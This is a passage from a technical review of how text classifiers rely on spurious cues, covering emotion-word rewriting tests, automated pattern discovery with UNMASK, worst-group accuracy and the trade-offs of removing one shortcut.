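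One possible reason is the number of exceptions. When the pattern holds for 99% of texts, about 20 texts break it in a set of 2,000, compared with about 100 in a set of 10,000. In the LessWrong experiments, the number of exceptions mattered more than their share of the training data. However, Gemma's accuracy with capitalization hardly changed (60.2% and 61.2%), and the difference for Llama could be partly chance because it comes from one seed.

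### What only a reversed set adds

Comparing accuracy with the cue kept and with no cue can show that a model does better with the cue. If accuracy without the cue also falls as the cue becomes more common in training, as it did here, the link between cue and label in the training data is the likely cause. Llama may have relied on the speaker number instead of learning to judge the sentence. But it may also have done worse partly because nearly every training sentence began with a prefix, which made a sentence without one unfamiliar. A reversed set would avoid this unfamiliarity by keeping the prefix and changing only the number.

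The comparison also can't show what happens when the cue and the text disagree. Gemma got 88.2% of sentences right without a speaker prefix, but with the wrong speaker it might get nearly as many right, or hardly any. BERT's results for "honestly" in GoEmotions show how much this can matter, since the word barely raised its score when the cue was kept but pushed its score below chance when the cue was reversed.

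An Amazon study, *Generative vs Discriminative*, does include test sentences whose cue conflicts with their label. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite SST-2 sentences, mostly putting positive ones in Gen Z slang and negative ones in Shakespearean English. In the test set, they assigned the styles at random. They divided the test sentences into four groups by label and style, and reported accuracy for the worst group. If a model relies on style, its worst group should be one where style and label conflict, so worst-group accuracy is much like accuracy on part of a reversed set.

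When 90% of the training sentences followed the pattern, BERT's worst-group accuracy was about 27%, and a GPT-2-based generative classifier's was close to zero. BERT predicts the label directly from the text, whereas a generative classifier estimates how probable the text would be under each label and chooses the label that makes it most probable. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that this approach can avoid shortcuts because it models all the features of the input. The GPT-2 result shows that it doesn't always avoid them. The comparison can't show that the generative approach caused the lower accuracy, because BERT and GPT-2 also differ in design and earlier training, and the language experiments used only one seed.

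The study also reports an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models, which is impossible if the test styles were random. Each of the four groups would then make up about a quarter of the test set, so even with perfect scores on every group but its worst, GPT-2 could reach only about 75% and BERT about 82%. The 90% figure would be possible if the test data kept the 90/10 pattern. Each conflicting group would then be only about 5% of the sentences, and near-total failure on one would lower overall accuracy by only about 5 points.

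## Emotion words rephrased away

Sosea and Caragea (2025), in *Hard Emotion Test Evaluation Sets for Language Models*, studied words that writers had chosen to express a feeling, such as "sad" or "thank you", whereas most of the cues so far had nothing to do with the right answer. Annotators rewrote texts to remove these words, keeping the meaning and the emotion, until BERT gave the wrong label. On the rewritten texts, the macro F1 of a much larger model, OPT-IML, fell from 0.65 to 0.15. The models clearly depend on explicit wording, but that need not be spurious, and the way the annotators selected the texts makes the fall look larger.

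### How the annotators rewrote the texts

The texts came from GoEmotions and from CancerEmo, a set of posts from an online health forum labelled with eight emotions. Sosea and Caragea trained BERT on each dataset and ran it on the test texts. It labelled 1,745 of 3,067 GoEmotions comments and 1,603 of 2,254 CancerEmo posts correctly. Five undergraduates then worked through the correctly labelled texts:

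1. The annotator rewrote the text with fewer or less explicit emotion words.
2. BERT labelled the new version, and the annotator saw its confidence in the right label.
3. If BERT was still right, the annotator tried again, up to four times in all.

The table follows one comment labelled "sadness".

| Version | The marriage | The relapse | BERT's confidence in sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Wife left me and I am just broken" | "relapsed tonight from 7 years clean" | 0.78 |
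| 1 | "my wife leaving" | "caused me to relapse" | 0.47 |
| 2 | "my wife abandoning me" | "stop being clean" | 0.42 |
| 3 | "my wife not wanting to be with me" | "stop being clean" | 0.48 |
| 4 | "my wife not wanting to be with me" | "pick up my old habits" | 0.23 (wrong label) |

The largest drop came at the first step, when the annotator removed "broken" and a remark about no longer seeing a point. Some texts needed only one change. Replacing "thank you" with "shout out to you" lowered BERT's confidence in the gratitude label from 0.99 to 0.21.

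Sosea and Caragea counted explicit emotion words with EmoLex, a list that links words to emotions. By the fourth version, the texts averaged about 0.33 words that matched their label, compared with 0.62 for the GoEmotions comments that BERT had misclassified from the start.

To check the rewriting, outside annotators judged whether 175 texts from each dataset kept the original meaning and emotion. Their agreement with the students was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The students had practised on three batches of 50 texts, and the share of rewritings that experts accepted rose from 86% to 96%.

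### Scores at each stage

The test set for each stage contains the latest version of all 1,745 rewritten GoEmotions comments. Once BERT misclassified a version, that version stayed in the later sets. Every set also contains the original text of the 1,322 comments that BERT misclassified at the start. The table gives macro F1.

| Model | Original | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
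| BERT | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| OPT-IML, no examples | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| OPT-IML, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

OPT-IML is a version of OPT trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning it on GoEmotions raised its score by 0.04 on the original set but by only 0.01 on the fourth set. On CancerEmo, the fine-tuned model fell from 0.80 to 0.14 and BERT from 0.73 to 0.09.

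Showing the models some rewritten texts helped a little. With rewritten examples in its prompt, OPT-IML scored 0.19 on the fourth GoEmotions set, the best result of any model. Adding 500 rewritten texts to BERT's training raised its score from 0.05 to 0.08, a gain about as large as the reported spread between runs.

Rewording alone does not explain the fall. Sosea and Caragea also machine-translated the texts into German and back, and the fine-tuned OPT-IML still scored 0.62. But the translations kept many of the emotion words, and Sosea and Caragea did not keep retranslating each text until BERT failed on it. This control therefore can't separate the effect of losing the words from the effect of selecting the texts.

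### A test set made from one model's mistakes

BERT's scores in the table follow almost entirely from the procedure. The first rewriting made BERT misclassify 523 comments, and the second another 705. After four attempts, BERT still classified only 93 correctly. The BERT model the annotators worked with must therefore get 57% of the original set right, 40% of the first rewritten set, 17% of the second, 8% of the third and 3% of the fourth. Its macro F1 falls in much the same way, to a final 0.05 that mainly reflects how persistent the annotators were.

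Scores are more informative for models that were not used to choose the texts. The unaltered comments are the same in every set, so they can't contribute to a gap in accuracy. The largest possible accuracy gap between the original and the fourth set is therefore 1,745 / 3,067, or 0.57. The fine-tuned OPT-IML's gap in macro F1 is 0.50, which is close to this limit.

OPT-IML got at most about 12% of the rewritten comments right, according to a rough calculation that treats macro F1 as accuracy. It got about 1,990 of the original comments right, and at least 250 of those must be among the 1,322 that BERT got wrong. Those 250 are also in the fourth set, where OPT-IML got only about 460 right in total, so it got at most 210 of the 1,745 rewritten comments right. The same calculation gives a limit of 19% for ChatGPT.

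So texts written to fool BERT also fooled much larger models most of the time. Perhaps all these models need the explicit words, but many of the rewritten texts may also have become ambiguous. Selecting texts because BERT misclassified them makes ambiguity more likely. Suppose each rewriting of a borderline comment had a 30% chance of changing BERT's answer for some reason unrelated to emotion words. At least one of four attempts would then change the answer 76% of the time.

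The same selection favours faulty rewritings. The last practice batch suggests that 4% of rewritings change the emotion. If these always fool BERT and the rest fool it 30% of the time, the faulty ones would make up about 12% of the successes.

The first set avoids much of this problem because it includes the first rewriting of every comment, whether or not BERT misclassified it. The gap between the original and the first set is 0.14 for the fine-tuned OPT-IML and 0.08 for ChatGPT. These gaps are better estimates of how much an ordinary rewriting lowers the score, although the first rewritings kept more emotion words than the later ones.

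### Losing evidence along with the word

Deleting "joyful" from a comment may remove the best evidence of joy and leave even an ideal reader less certain, whereas deleting "honestly" from a review removes no evidence about the writer's opinion. We should therefore expect scores to fall somewhat when emotion words are removed, even for a model that uses words properly.

The rewriting also doubled the number of texts that Sosea and Caragea call "misleading", meaning that they contain words that suggest a different emotion from their label. One example is a sarcastic comment, labeled anger, that uses "amazing" and "love" about a last-minute rule change. Misleading texts work more like a test set with reversed cues than one with the cues removed.

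In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) show how much such additions can matter. They tested RoBERTa-large on sentence pairs that share most of their words, but in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. It got 93.6% right on pairs from MNLI, the dataset it was trained on, but only 56.2% on pairs from HANS, which use constructions that are rare in MNLI. Word overlap alone can't explain the difference, since it was high in both sets. Similarly, a model may miss the sadness in "pick up my old habits" because it does not connect the phrase with drugs.

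### Whether people still recognise the emotion

The best argument for the test is that people still saw the same emotion in the rewritten texts. If they did, the texts still contained enough evidence of the emotion, and a model that understood them should have identified it.

The check only partly supports this defence. The outside annotators judged whether two versions expressed the same emotion, which is easier than naming the emotion from the rewritten version alone. Alpha also measures how much the judges agreed, not how many texts passed. In a stronger check, people would see only the rewritten texts and have their answers scored like a model's.

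In *IEST*, Klinger, De Clercq and colleagues (2018) ran a competition on implicit emotion. They collected tweets in which "that", "because" or "when" followed an emotion word, hid the emotion word and asked which of six emotions it expressed. The best of 30 teams reached a macro F1 of 71%, and a simple model based on single words and word pairs reached 60%. People reached only 45% on a sample of 900 tweets, and when given two guesses, they included the right emotion 57% of the time.

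People evidently identify emotions much less accurately when the emotion word is removed. The comparison is strict, because the correct label was the word the writer had used, and several emotions could often fit. Sosea and Caragea's annotators tried to preserve the emotion, so their texts may be easier for people. Still, given this result, it is unsafe to assume that human readers would score well on them.

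Hiding a word can also create a new cue. The competition's organisers did not check for a space before the emotion word, so "unhappy" became "un" followed by a blank. Several of the joy tweets that every team got right contained this "un". Klinger and colleagues suspect that the systems used such regularities, which could help explain how they outscored people. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) gave large language models the similar task of filling in emotion words hidden in social media posts.

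### Newer models and texts without emotion words

No published results seem to exist for models newer than ChatGPT on Sosea and Caragea's sets, but two papers by one researcher use texts written without emotion words from the start. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) presents 192 short stories that each evoke one of eight emotions through the situation alone. In one, a man discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. Each story has a neutral counterpart with the same people and objects. In the counterpart to this one, the fund has grown by 4%.

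A classifier trained on GoEmotions identified the intended emotion in only 5.2% of the stories, compared with 82.5% of a separate set of texts with emotion words. It still rated the stories as more emotional than their neutral counterparts. The stories were not selected for their ability to fool a model, so they are useful independent evidence. But the texts with emotion words came from another source, so the two sets differ in more than vocabulary.

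Larger models hold more of the information. In an earlier experiment, *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) fitted linear probes to the activations of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models as they read 96 such stories. It scored the probes by AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks texts that have an emotion above texts that don't. Scores for telling the eight emotions apart were 4.6 to 6.7% lower than on texts with emotion words for models with 1 billion parameters, and 1.1 to 1.9% lower for models with 8 or 9 billion. As with Singh's probes, the information in the activations may not affect the model's answer.

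Current models also score lower on some implicit emotions. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) reports that, in Chinese, GPT-5 scored 66.94 on apparent emotions and 57.60 on hidden ones, while Claude scored 66.95 and 48.16. In English, no model scored above 38.33 on hidden emotions. These gaps are not comparable with Sosea and Caragea's, because working out what someone conceals is harder than naming what they show. Some labels are also debatable. In one scene, a junior employee responds to vague criticism by asking for specific suggestions. Most models chose "grievance", but the labeled answer was "aversion/dissatisfaction".

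### Topics as cues for emotions

When a text has no emotion words, a model may rely on its topic instead. Wegge and Klinger (2023), in *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, used software to sort the texts in six datasets by topic. In ISEAR, a collection of people's reports of emotional events, death was associated with sadness and alcohol with disgust. A classifier that learned to associate death with sadness might label a text about organising an aunt's funeral as sad, even if the writer was proud of having organised it.

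To test for this, they trained classifiers on all topics but one, then compared scores on the omitted topic with scores on the others. They repeated this for every topic, so differences in difficulty between topics should largely cancel out. On ISEAR, the average F1 was 68% for topics included in training and 59% for omitted ones. In the other four datasets labelled with emotions, the gap was between 1 and 5 points.

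A classifier that has never seen texts about death may do badly on them because it relied on other topics or because it never learned how people write about grief. Both probably contribute to the 9 points. In one error that does look like a shortcut, a classifier trained without the topic of death labelled a report of a close friend's death "joy". Wegge and Klinger suspect that the word "friends" caused this, since it belongs to a topic associated with joy.

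Deleting the most typical topic words did not help. On ISEAR the score for missing topics stayed at 59%, and on a similar but smaller dataset it fell from 69% to 54%. Wegge and Klinger conclude that the deletion also removed useful information, the same difficulty as with "joyful". A training method that penalises a model for encoding the topic raised the ISEAR score to 65%, but it lowered the score on a set of political tweets from 46% to 23%.

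### Which words are spurious?

Whether the fall from 0.65 to 0.15 counts as evidence of spurious reliance depends on what "spurious" means. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view in *Competency Problems*, where they argue that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a language understanding task. "Amazing" occurs mostly in favourable film reviews, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. In an ideal dataset with two equally common labels, each label would therefore have a 50% probability given any single word.

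Real datasets never meet this standard. A word that occurs 100 times must appear with one label about 60 times to differ significantly from 50%, before any correction for testing many words. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, 51% is enough, so more words count as spurious in larger datasets.

Editing doesn't easily solve the problem either. Gardner and colleagues calculate, under strong simplifying assumptions, that edits to a biased dataset can in practice remove these correlations only if they change the correct label about half the time. Sosea and Caragea's annotators always tried to keep the label, so their rewriting may just replace one correlation with another. For example, "shout out" might become correlated with gratitude in place of "thank you".

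Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, answers Gardner and colleagues with a small model of restaurant reviews. Every sentence has a food, a verb phrase and an adjective, as in "The pizza was not greasy." Only the verb phrase and the adjective determine the sentiment. The four combinations of food and sentiment have these probabilities:

- pizza and positive, or sushi and negative: (1 + α)/4 each
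- pizza and negative, or sushi and positive: (1 − α)/4 each

The probability that a pizza review is positive is then (1 + α)/2. If α is 0.6, this is 80%, so "pizza" predicts a positive label. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment, so the label is *invariant* under this edit even though it is not independent of the word.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose these four sentences are equally common:

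| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious. | Positive |
| The pizza was not disappointing. | Positive |
| The pizza was disappointing. | Negative |
| The pizza was not delicious. | Negative |

Half the sentences with "delicious" are positive, and so are half of those with "not", so neither word alone predicts the label and both pass Gardner and colleagues' test. Yet adding or removing "not" always reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that researchers can't identify the harmful correlations by counting words without some knowledge of the task, and that they should concentrate on words that predict the label even though replacing them shouldn't change it.

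"Honestly" in the Yelp experiment is such a word, so it is spurious under both views. The views differ on "joyful" and often on "not". If "not" is more common in unfavourable reviews, Gardner and colleagues would count that correlation as spurious, while Eisenstein would point out that a model has to use the word to get the answer right.

Joshi and colleagues draw a finer distinction, between necessary and sufficient words. A word is *necessary* to the extent that replacing it would change the label, and *sufficient* to the extent that adding it to a text with a different label would change that text's label to the original one. They estimate both partly from knowledge of the task, and similar judgement gives the following for the three words.

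| Word | Does replacing it change the label? | Does adding it produce the label? |
|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | No | No |
| "Not" | Often | Only in some contexts |
| "Joyful" | Often, unless other words also express joy | Often, but negation or sarcasm can prevent it |

Eisenstein's criterion is more useful for a claim about shortcuts, because it separates "honestly" from words that a good reader also needs. Gardner and colleagues' standard suits the question of whether a model can combine words instead of reacting to them one at a time. They accept that using "amazing" is sensible if the only aim is to classify reviews accurately.

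A fair test of overreliance on "joyful" keeps the word and changes the rest of the sentence, rather than adding or removing the word as with "honestly". For example, a model that answers "joy" for both "Everyone there was joyful" and "Nobody there was joyful" is relying too much on the word. Some of Sosea and Caragea's misleading texts come close to this design, but the paper does not report the models' scores on them separately.

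## Cues found in existing data

Experiments with planted words show that a classifier can learn a shortcut, but most classifiers in use learned from unaltered data. To test whether such a classifier relies on a shortcut, researchers first have to find likely cues in the data and build test sets around them.

### Ranking suspicious words

Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, searched for spurious words in three steps. They first ranked words by how much attention a BERT sentiment classifier gave them. They then compared the rankings for film and restaurant reviews, since "terrific" should matter in both but "Spielberg" only in film reviews. Finally, they replaced each remaining word with synonyms or similar names and measured how much the classifier's accuracy changed. This last step was meant to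 avoid labelling words such as "delicious" as spurious, since they express an opinion even though they matter only in restaurant reviews.

One example is a review that calls Spielberg "a great spinner of a yarn" but says he disappointed the reviewer this time. The classifier labelled it positive. With "Lee" or "Scott" in place of "Spielberg", it labelled the review negative, although "great" was still there.

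Three annotators then judged whether each word on the list determined the sentiment of sample sentences. For SST-2, they judged 2% of the top 50 words spurious after the first step, 4% after the second and 32% after the third, so most words on the final list did express sentiment. For reviews of kitchen products, the final figure was 100%, with brand names such as "Pyrex" high on the list.

These percentages show whether people consider a word relevant, not how much the model relies on it. The replacements do test that reliance, but some also damage the text. Replacing "bread" with "loaf" in one review produced "keep loaf I made fresh" and changed the predicted label, perhaps only because the new wording was odd. Hiding the spurious words during training changed accuracy on other kinds of review by between −0.2 and +1.4 points, so either these words did little harm or the search missed more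 important ones.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew and colleagues (2023) needed only one dataset. Their opening example is the word "performances", which often appears in praise such as "stunning performances". A classifier that treats the word itself as praise may label "lackluster performances" as positive.

One way to find spurious words is to compare a word's nearest neighbours, the words the model represents most similarly to it, before and after fine-tuning. In SST-2, the nearest neighbours of "spielberg" changed from names such as "goldberg" to words such as "exquisite" and "remarkable". When words were ranked by how much the sentiment of their neighbours changed, 53% of the top 50 SST-2 words were spurious, compared with 32% for Wang and colleagues' method.

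To measure the harm, Chew and colleagues selected Amazon reviews for training so that "book" appeared with positive labels and "movie" with negative ones. RoBERTa got 95.7% right on test reviews with the same link, but only 53.3% on a set where every review contained one of the words and the link did not hold. A control model trained on randomly chosen reviews scored 94.8% and 95.6% on the two sets. The second set was evidently no harder, so the selected training data must explain the 42.4-point gap. But the researchers created the link themselves, so the result doesn't show how much harm "spielberg" does in SST-2.

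### How UNMASK finds patterns

Ravuru and Srivastava automated both the search and the test. Their system, UNMASK, looks for any pattern that a line of code can check, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It works as follows, with the numbers for MNLI:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. This produced 625 candidates.
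2. The system merges near-duplicates and repairs or discards faulty code, leaving 172.
3. It runs every pattern on 5,000 training texts and checks whether the pattern goes with a label more often than chance would explain. A pattern has to pass on 70% of the texts and again on the other 30%.
4. It ranks the remaining patterns by how strongly they are associated with the label, how much of the label's texts they cover and how well they predict it. It keeps the top ten.

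The *odds ratio* measures the association between a pattern and a label. It is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. Negation in the second sentence of a pair has an odds ratio of 2.86 for the label "contradiction", which means that the two sentences can't both be true.

Searching for patterns can find cues that counting single words misses. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the ten words most closely associated with a label were all insults. UNMASK's patterns also included mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation, and covered six of the eight identity groups that annotators had marked.

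### Checking that the model uses a pattern

UNMASK starts with a quick check on existing texts. It takes texts that contain a pattern but don't have the label associated with it, and tests whether the model wrongly predicts that label more often than it does for texts without the pattern. All ten MNLI patterns passed this check for both BERT and RoBERTa.

The stricter check uses edited texts. GPT-4o rewrites a text to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The pattern's own code confirms that it is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label still fits. The result is a cue-removed test set. For each text, UNMASK calculates

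Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

where p is the probability the model gives to the pattern's label. UNMASK counts a pattern as used if the average probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and a paired test gives a p-value below 0.01.

The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa. For each model, they confirmed the same patterns with all three training seeds. The table shows five of the patterns, and the changes in probability it lists appear to be for BERT.

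| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average change, points | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is" or similar in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
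| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last pattern as evidence that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. The claim is true in general, but this pattern is a poor example. Its average change is larger than that of the pattern above it, which passed. It failed because the test used only 27 edited texts and so had about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect, which makes "Undecided" a fairer verdict than "No".

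Some of the confirmed changes may also be overestimates. The edited texts came from the training data and had the pattern's label, so BERT had already learned to label them correctly, and almost any rewording might make it less confident. A human reviewer found that 5 of 50 MNLI edits had shifted the meaning slightly, such as by changing "never" to "rarely". If such shifts lowered the probability by 80 percentage points on a tenth of the texts, they alone would lower the average by 8 points, as much as for some of the confirmed patterns.

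RoBERTa provides a partial check, because it was tested on the same edited texts. For three patterns its probabilities hardly changed on average, so those edits probably didn't change the meaning much. A more complete check would use placebo edits, which reword a text just as heavily but leave the pattern in place. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows why this matters in a similar test for image classifiers. The test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits when it compared them with minor changes such as cropping, but none when it compared them with another edit of the same kind.

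The best evidence that BERT used the overlap patterns comes from HANS, where word overlap is misleading. Retraining BERT with UNMASK's patterns raised its HANS accuracy by 12.6 points to 65.0%, while its MNLI accuracy changed by no more than 1.2 points. This test did not use UNMASK's edited texts.

On CivilComments, the edits confirmed all ten patterns for both models, with changes of 24 to 67 points. The largest change was for words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are arguably good evidence of toxicity. When a comment contained several patterns, the edit removed them together, so each pattern's figure is an upper limit on its contribution.

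### Why UNMASK found no shortcuts in sentiment data

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied UNMASK to a BERT model trained on SST-2 and another trained on IMDB, using one seed. UNMASK found ten patterns in each dataset, all groups of opinion words such as "bad", "worst" and "terrible". Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns occurred often enough to test. The edits confirmed none of them, and the average changes were only 0.26 points for SST-2 and 0.67 points for IMDB.

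Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct result, because the task is about opinion words. The result doesn't show that BERT ignores those words, though one passage in their appendix suggests that it does. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so a rewritten review expressed the same opinion in other words, and BERT's answer would stay the same whether it ignored "terrible" or understood both wordings. Sosea and Caragea got far larger drops from rewriting emotional comments, partly because their annotators kept trying until BERT failed.

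The result also provides little evidence about names such as "Spielberg", because the search is unlikely to find rare cues. The actors' names that Eshuijs and colleagues planted had an effect even at a frequency of 0.1%. In UNMASK's sample of 5,000 texts, a name that rare would appear about five times, and only once or twice among the 1,500 texts used for the second statistical test. If it appeared in two reviews, both would be positive by chance a quarter of the time. To pass the test, a name would have to appear in about five or six of the 1,500 texts, always with the same label.

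Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that a line of code can't capture every cue. UNMASK would miss a writing style such as Shakespeare's or Hemingway's, although style was one of the strongest planted cues for BERT and Llama 3.

### Selecting texts instead of editing them

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* defines the ideal comparison as one in which the test data differ from the training data only in the link between cue and label. Editing texts can come close to this, but texts selected from existing data may also differ in difficulty. For example, a negative review that names Spielberg may be more likely to mix praise with criticism, as the one about the "spinner of a yarn" does, which would make it harder to classify even without the name.

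But selection has the advantage that researchers don't need to know what the cue is. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, divided datasets into texts that fit the data's common patterns and texts that defy them. They trained models only on the first group and tested them on the second. They tried three ways of finding the texts that defy the patterns:

- **Hard to learn:** texts for which a small RoBERTa model had low confidence in the correct label throughout training.
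- **Partial input:** texts that were hard to learn for a model that saw only part of the input, such as the second of two sentences. A model that does well on such incomplete input must be using a shortcut.
- **Minority label:** texts whose label differs from the most common label among similar texts.

The experiments used three natural language inference datasets and one dataset of question pairs, but no sentiment data. The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy on MNLI, in percent. The random subset is the same size as the set of texts that fit the pattern, about 79% of the training data.

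| Test texts | Trained on all texts | Trained on a random subset | Trained on pattern-fitting texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.4 | 90.3 | 88.4 |
| Hard to learn | 59.9 | 59.5 | 51.7 |
| Partial input | 79.7 | 79.7 | 68.2 |
| Minority label | 71.9 | 71.9 | 50.5 |

The model trained on pattern-fitting texts scores 37.9 points lower on the minority-label texts than on all texts. However, these scores come from different sets of texts, and even the model trained on a random subset scores 18.4 points lower on the minority-label texts. This is partly because those texts may be harder and partly because ordinary training data also contains the patterns.

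It is better to compare the models on the same test texts. On the minority-label texts, training on pattern-fitting texts instead of a random subset lowers accuracy by 21.4 points. Neither the difficulty of the test texts nor the amount of training data can explain this drop. On the full test set, the same change lowers accuracy by only about 2 points.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a cue. When Reif and Schwartz removed training texts, they may also have removed other useful information, especially if those texts were difficult. Researchers also can't check by editing the cue out of the texts, because no one has identified it.

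Another problem with the hard-to-learn texts is that the researchers chose them because a similar model had failed on them. On WANLI, another inference dataset, RoBERTa-large got only 19.7% of them right even after training on all the data, while guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. Some of these texts may be ambiguous or have the wrong label.

The clearest sign of a shortcut comes from QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. After training on pattern-fitting texts, RoBERTa-large got 31.3% of the minority-label pairs right, compared with 71.8% after training on a random subset. A model that always chose the most common label among similar texts would score zero on these pairs.

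### Accuracy in the worst group

Many papers on natural cues report *worst-group accuracy* instead of a gap. Researchers divide the test texts into groups by their correct label y and by whether they contain the cue s, then report the lowest accuracy of any group:

worst-group accuracy = min over all y and s of accuracy(y, s)

Two labels and one cue make four groups. The table compares three invented models on test sets built like those in the earlier worked example. Model A is the model from that example.

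| Model | Positive, with cue | Positive, without | Negative, with cue | Negative, without | Worst group | Cue-kept minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

A and B have the same worst-group accuracy, but B does not rely on the cue and is just bad at recognising negative reviews. C has the highest worst-group accuracy and also the largest gap. The gap is therefore a better measure of reliance on the cue, though worst-group accuracy is a good measure of how poorly a model can perform on one kind of text.

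Unlike gaps, worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on how often researchers inserted the cue, and opposite effects in two classes can't cancel out. But it is sensitive to noise, because the lowest of many scores is often low by chance. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in each of 16 separate groups of 100 texts, its measured worst-group accuracy would average about 73%.

*Generative vs Discriminative* uses worst-group accuracy to detect shortcuts in real-world datasets, but results on CivilComments show why this can be unsafe. Ravuru and Srivastava report that BERT's accuracy was 92.6% on average and 59.0% in the worst of 16 groups, defined by toxicity and by the identity a comment mentions. Retraining BERT's last layer with UNMASK's patterns raised worst-group accuracy to 71.8% and lowered average accuracy to 91.0%.

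Part of that improvement may be unrelated to identity words. Chew and colleagues found that only 8% of the comments in a dataset from the same source were toxic, so an ordinary classifier may choose "not toxic" too often and miss toxic comments about any group. The retraining used equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, which would correct this tendency even if the model still used identity words.

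Worst-group accuracy can also hide a trade-off among the other groups. With a different retraining method, UNMASK's patterns gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.0%, compared with 69.3% for patterns based on single words. UNMASK's patterns were more accurate on all eight groups of non-toxic comments but less accurate on all eight groups of toxic ones. The better choice depends on whether blocking harmless comments about a group is worse than letting abuse through.

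### Testing natural and inserted cues together

Researchers use natural cues to test whether a problem exists in real data, and they insert cues when they need to know exactly what the model should ignore. Li and colleagues tested Shortcut Guardrail, their method for correcting a model after training, on both kinds of cue. The method uses *gradients*, which measure how sensitive a prediction is to each word, to find words with a suspiciously large influence. It then trains a small add-on to keep the model's representation of a text similar when any single word is hidden.

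Li and colleagues report that this improved both overall and worst-group accuracy when the link between cue and label changed. In CivilComments, the corrected model's worst-group accuracy was 74.8% with natural cues, and its overall accuracy was 57.2% with an inserted cue. Overall accuracy can't be lower than worst-group accuracy, so the model did much better with the natural cues than with the inserted one.

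The other scores with inserted cues were 48.8% on Yelp-ST, 62.7% on GoEmo-ST and 32.3% on MNLI, where guessing would give about the same result. How good the Yelp score is depends on the cue strength. If the test used reversed reviews like those of Zhou and colleagues, 48.8% would be well above the 36.4% that ordinary BERT scores at full strength, but below the 54.2% it scores at a strength of 0.8.

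A remedy for natural cues may also fail on inserted ones for a reason that matters little in practice. *Shortcuts in the Tail* describes a method that keeps only the largest components of the changes that fine-tuning made to a model. On four classification benchmarks, it reduced the gap, by up to five times on CivilComments, while lowering accuracy by under 2 points. But in a test where the model could learn only a shortcut from fine-tuning, the method just returned the model to its state before fine-tuning, because there was no useful learning to keep.

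### Cues that nobody tested

Correcting a model's reliance on one cue may make an untested cue more harmful. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) studied this problem using images that contained more than one shortcut. Alavi gives a simple mathematical account of the problem.

Alavi's model assigns a weight to the proper evidence and to each shortcut. A shortcut adds its weight when it points to the right label and subtracts it when it points to the wrong one, and the language model is right if the total is above zero. Suppose the proper evidence in a review has a weight of 1, "honestly" also has a weight of 1, and an actor's name has a weight of 1.5. The table shows what happens if researchers train the language model to ignore "honestly".

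| "Honestly" | Name | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Helps | 3.5 (right) | 2.5 (right) |
| Misleads | Helps | 1.5 (right) | 2.5 (right) |
| Helps | Misleads | 0.5 (right) | −0.5 (wrong) |
| Misleads | Misleads | −1.5 (wrong) | −0.5 (wrong) |

In the third row, "honestly" had been compensating for the misleading name, and without it the model gets these reviews wrong. Among reviews where "honestly" helps, the accuracy gap between helpful and misleading names rises from zero to 100 points, although the name's weight hasn't changed. Alavi proves that removing a shortcut from this model can never lower worst-group accuracy over all such combinations, even though it lowers accuracy in some groups.

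Experiments with photographs showed the same pattern. Alavi pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds and added a watermark to some pictures, so both the background and the watermark predicted the type of bird. Training the classifier to ignore the background lowered its accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. The same training raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of pictures from 66.5% to 93.4%, and training the classifier to ignore both cues raised it to 98.2%.

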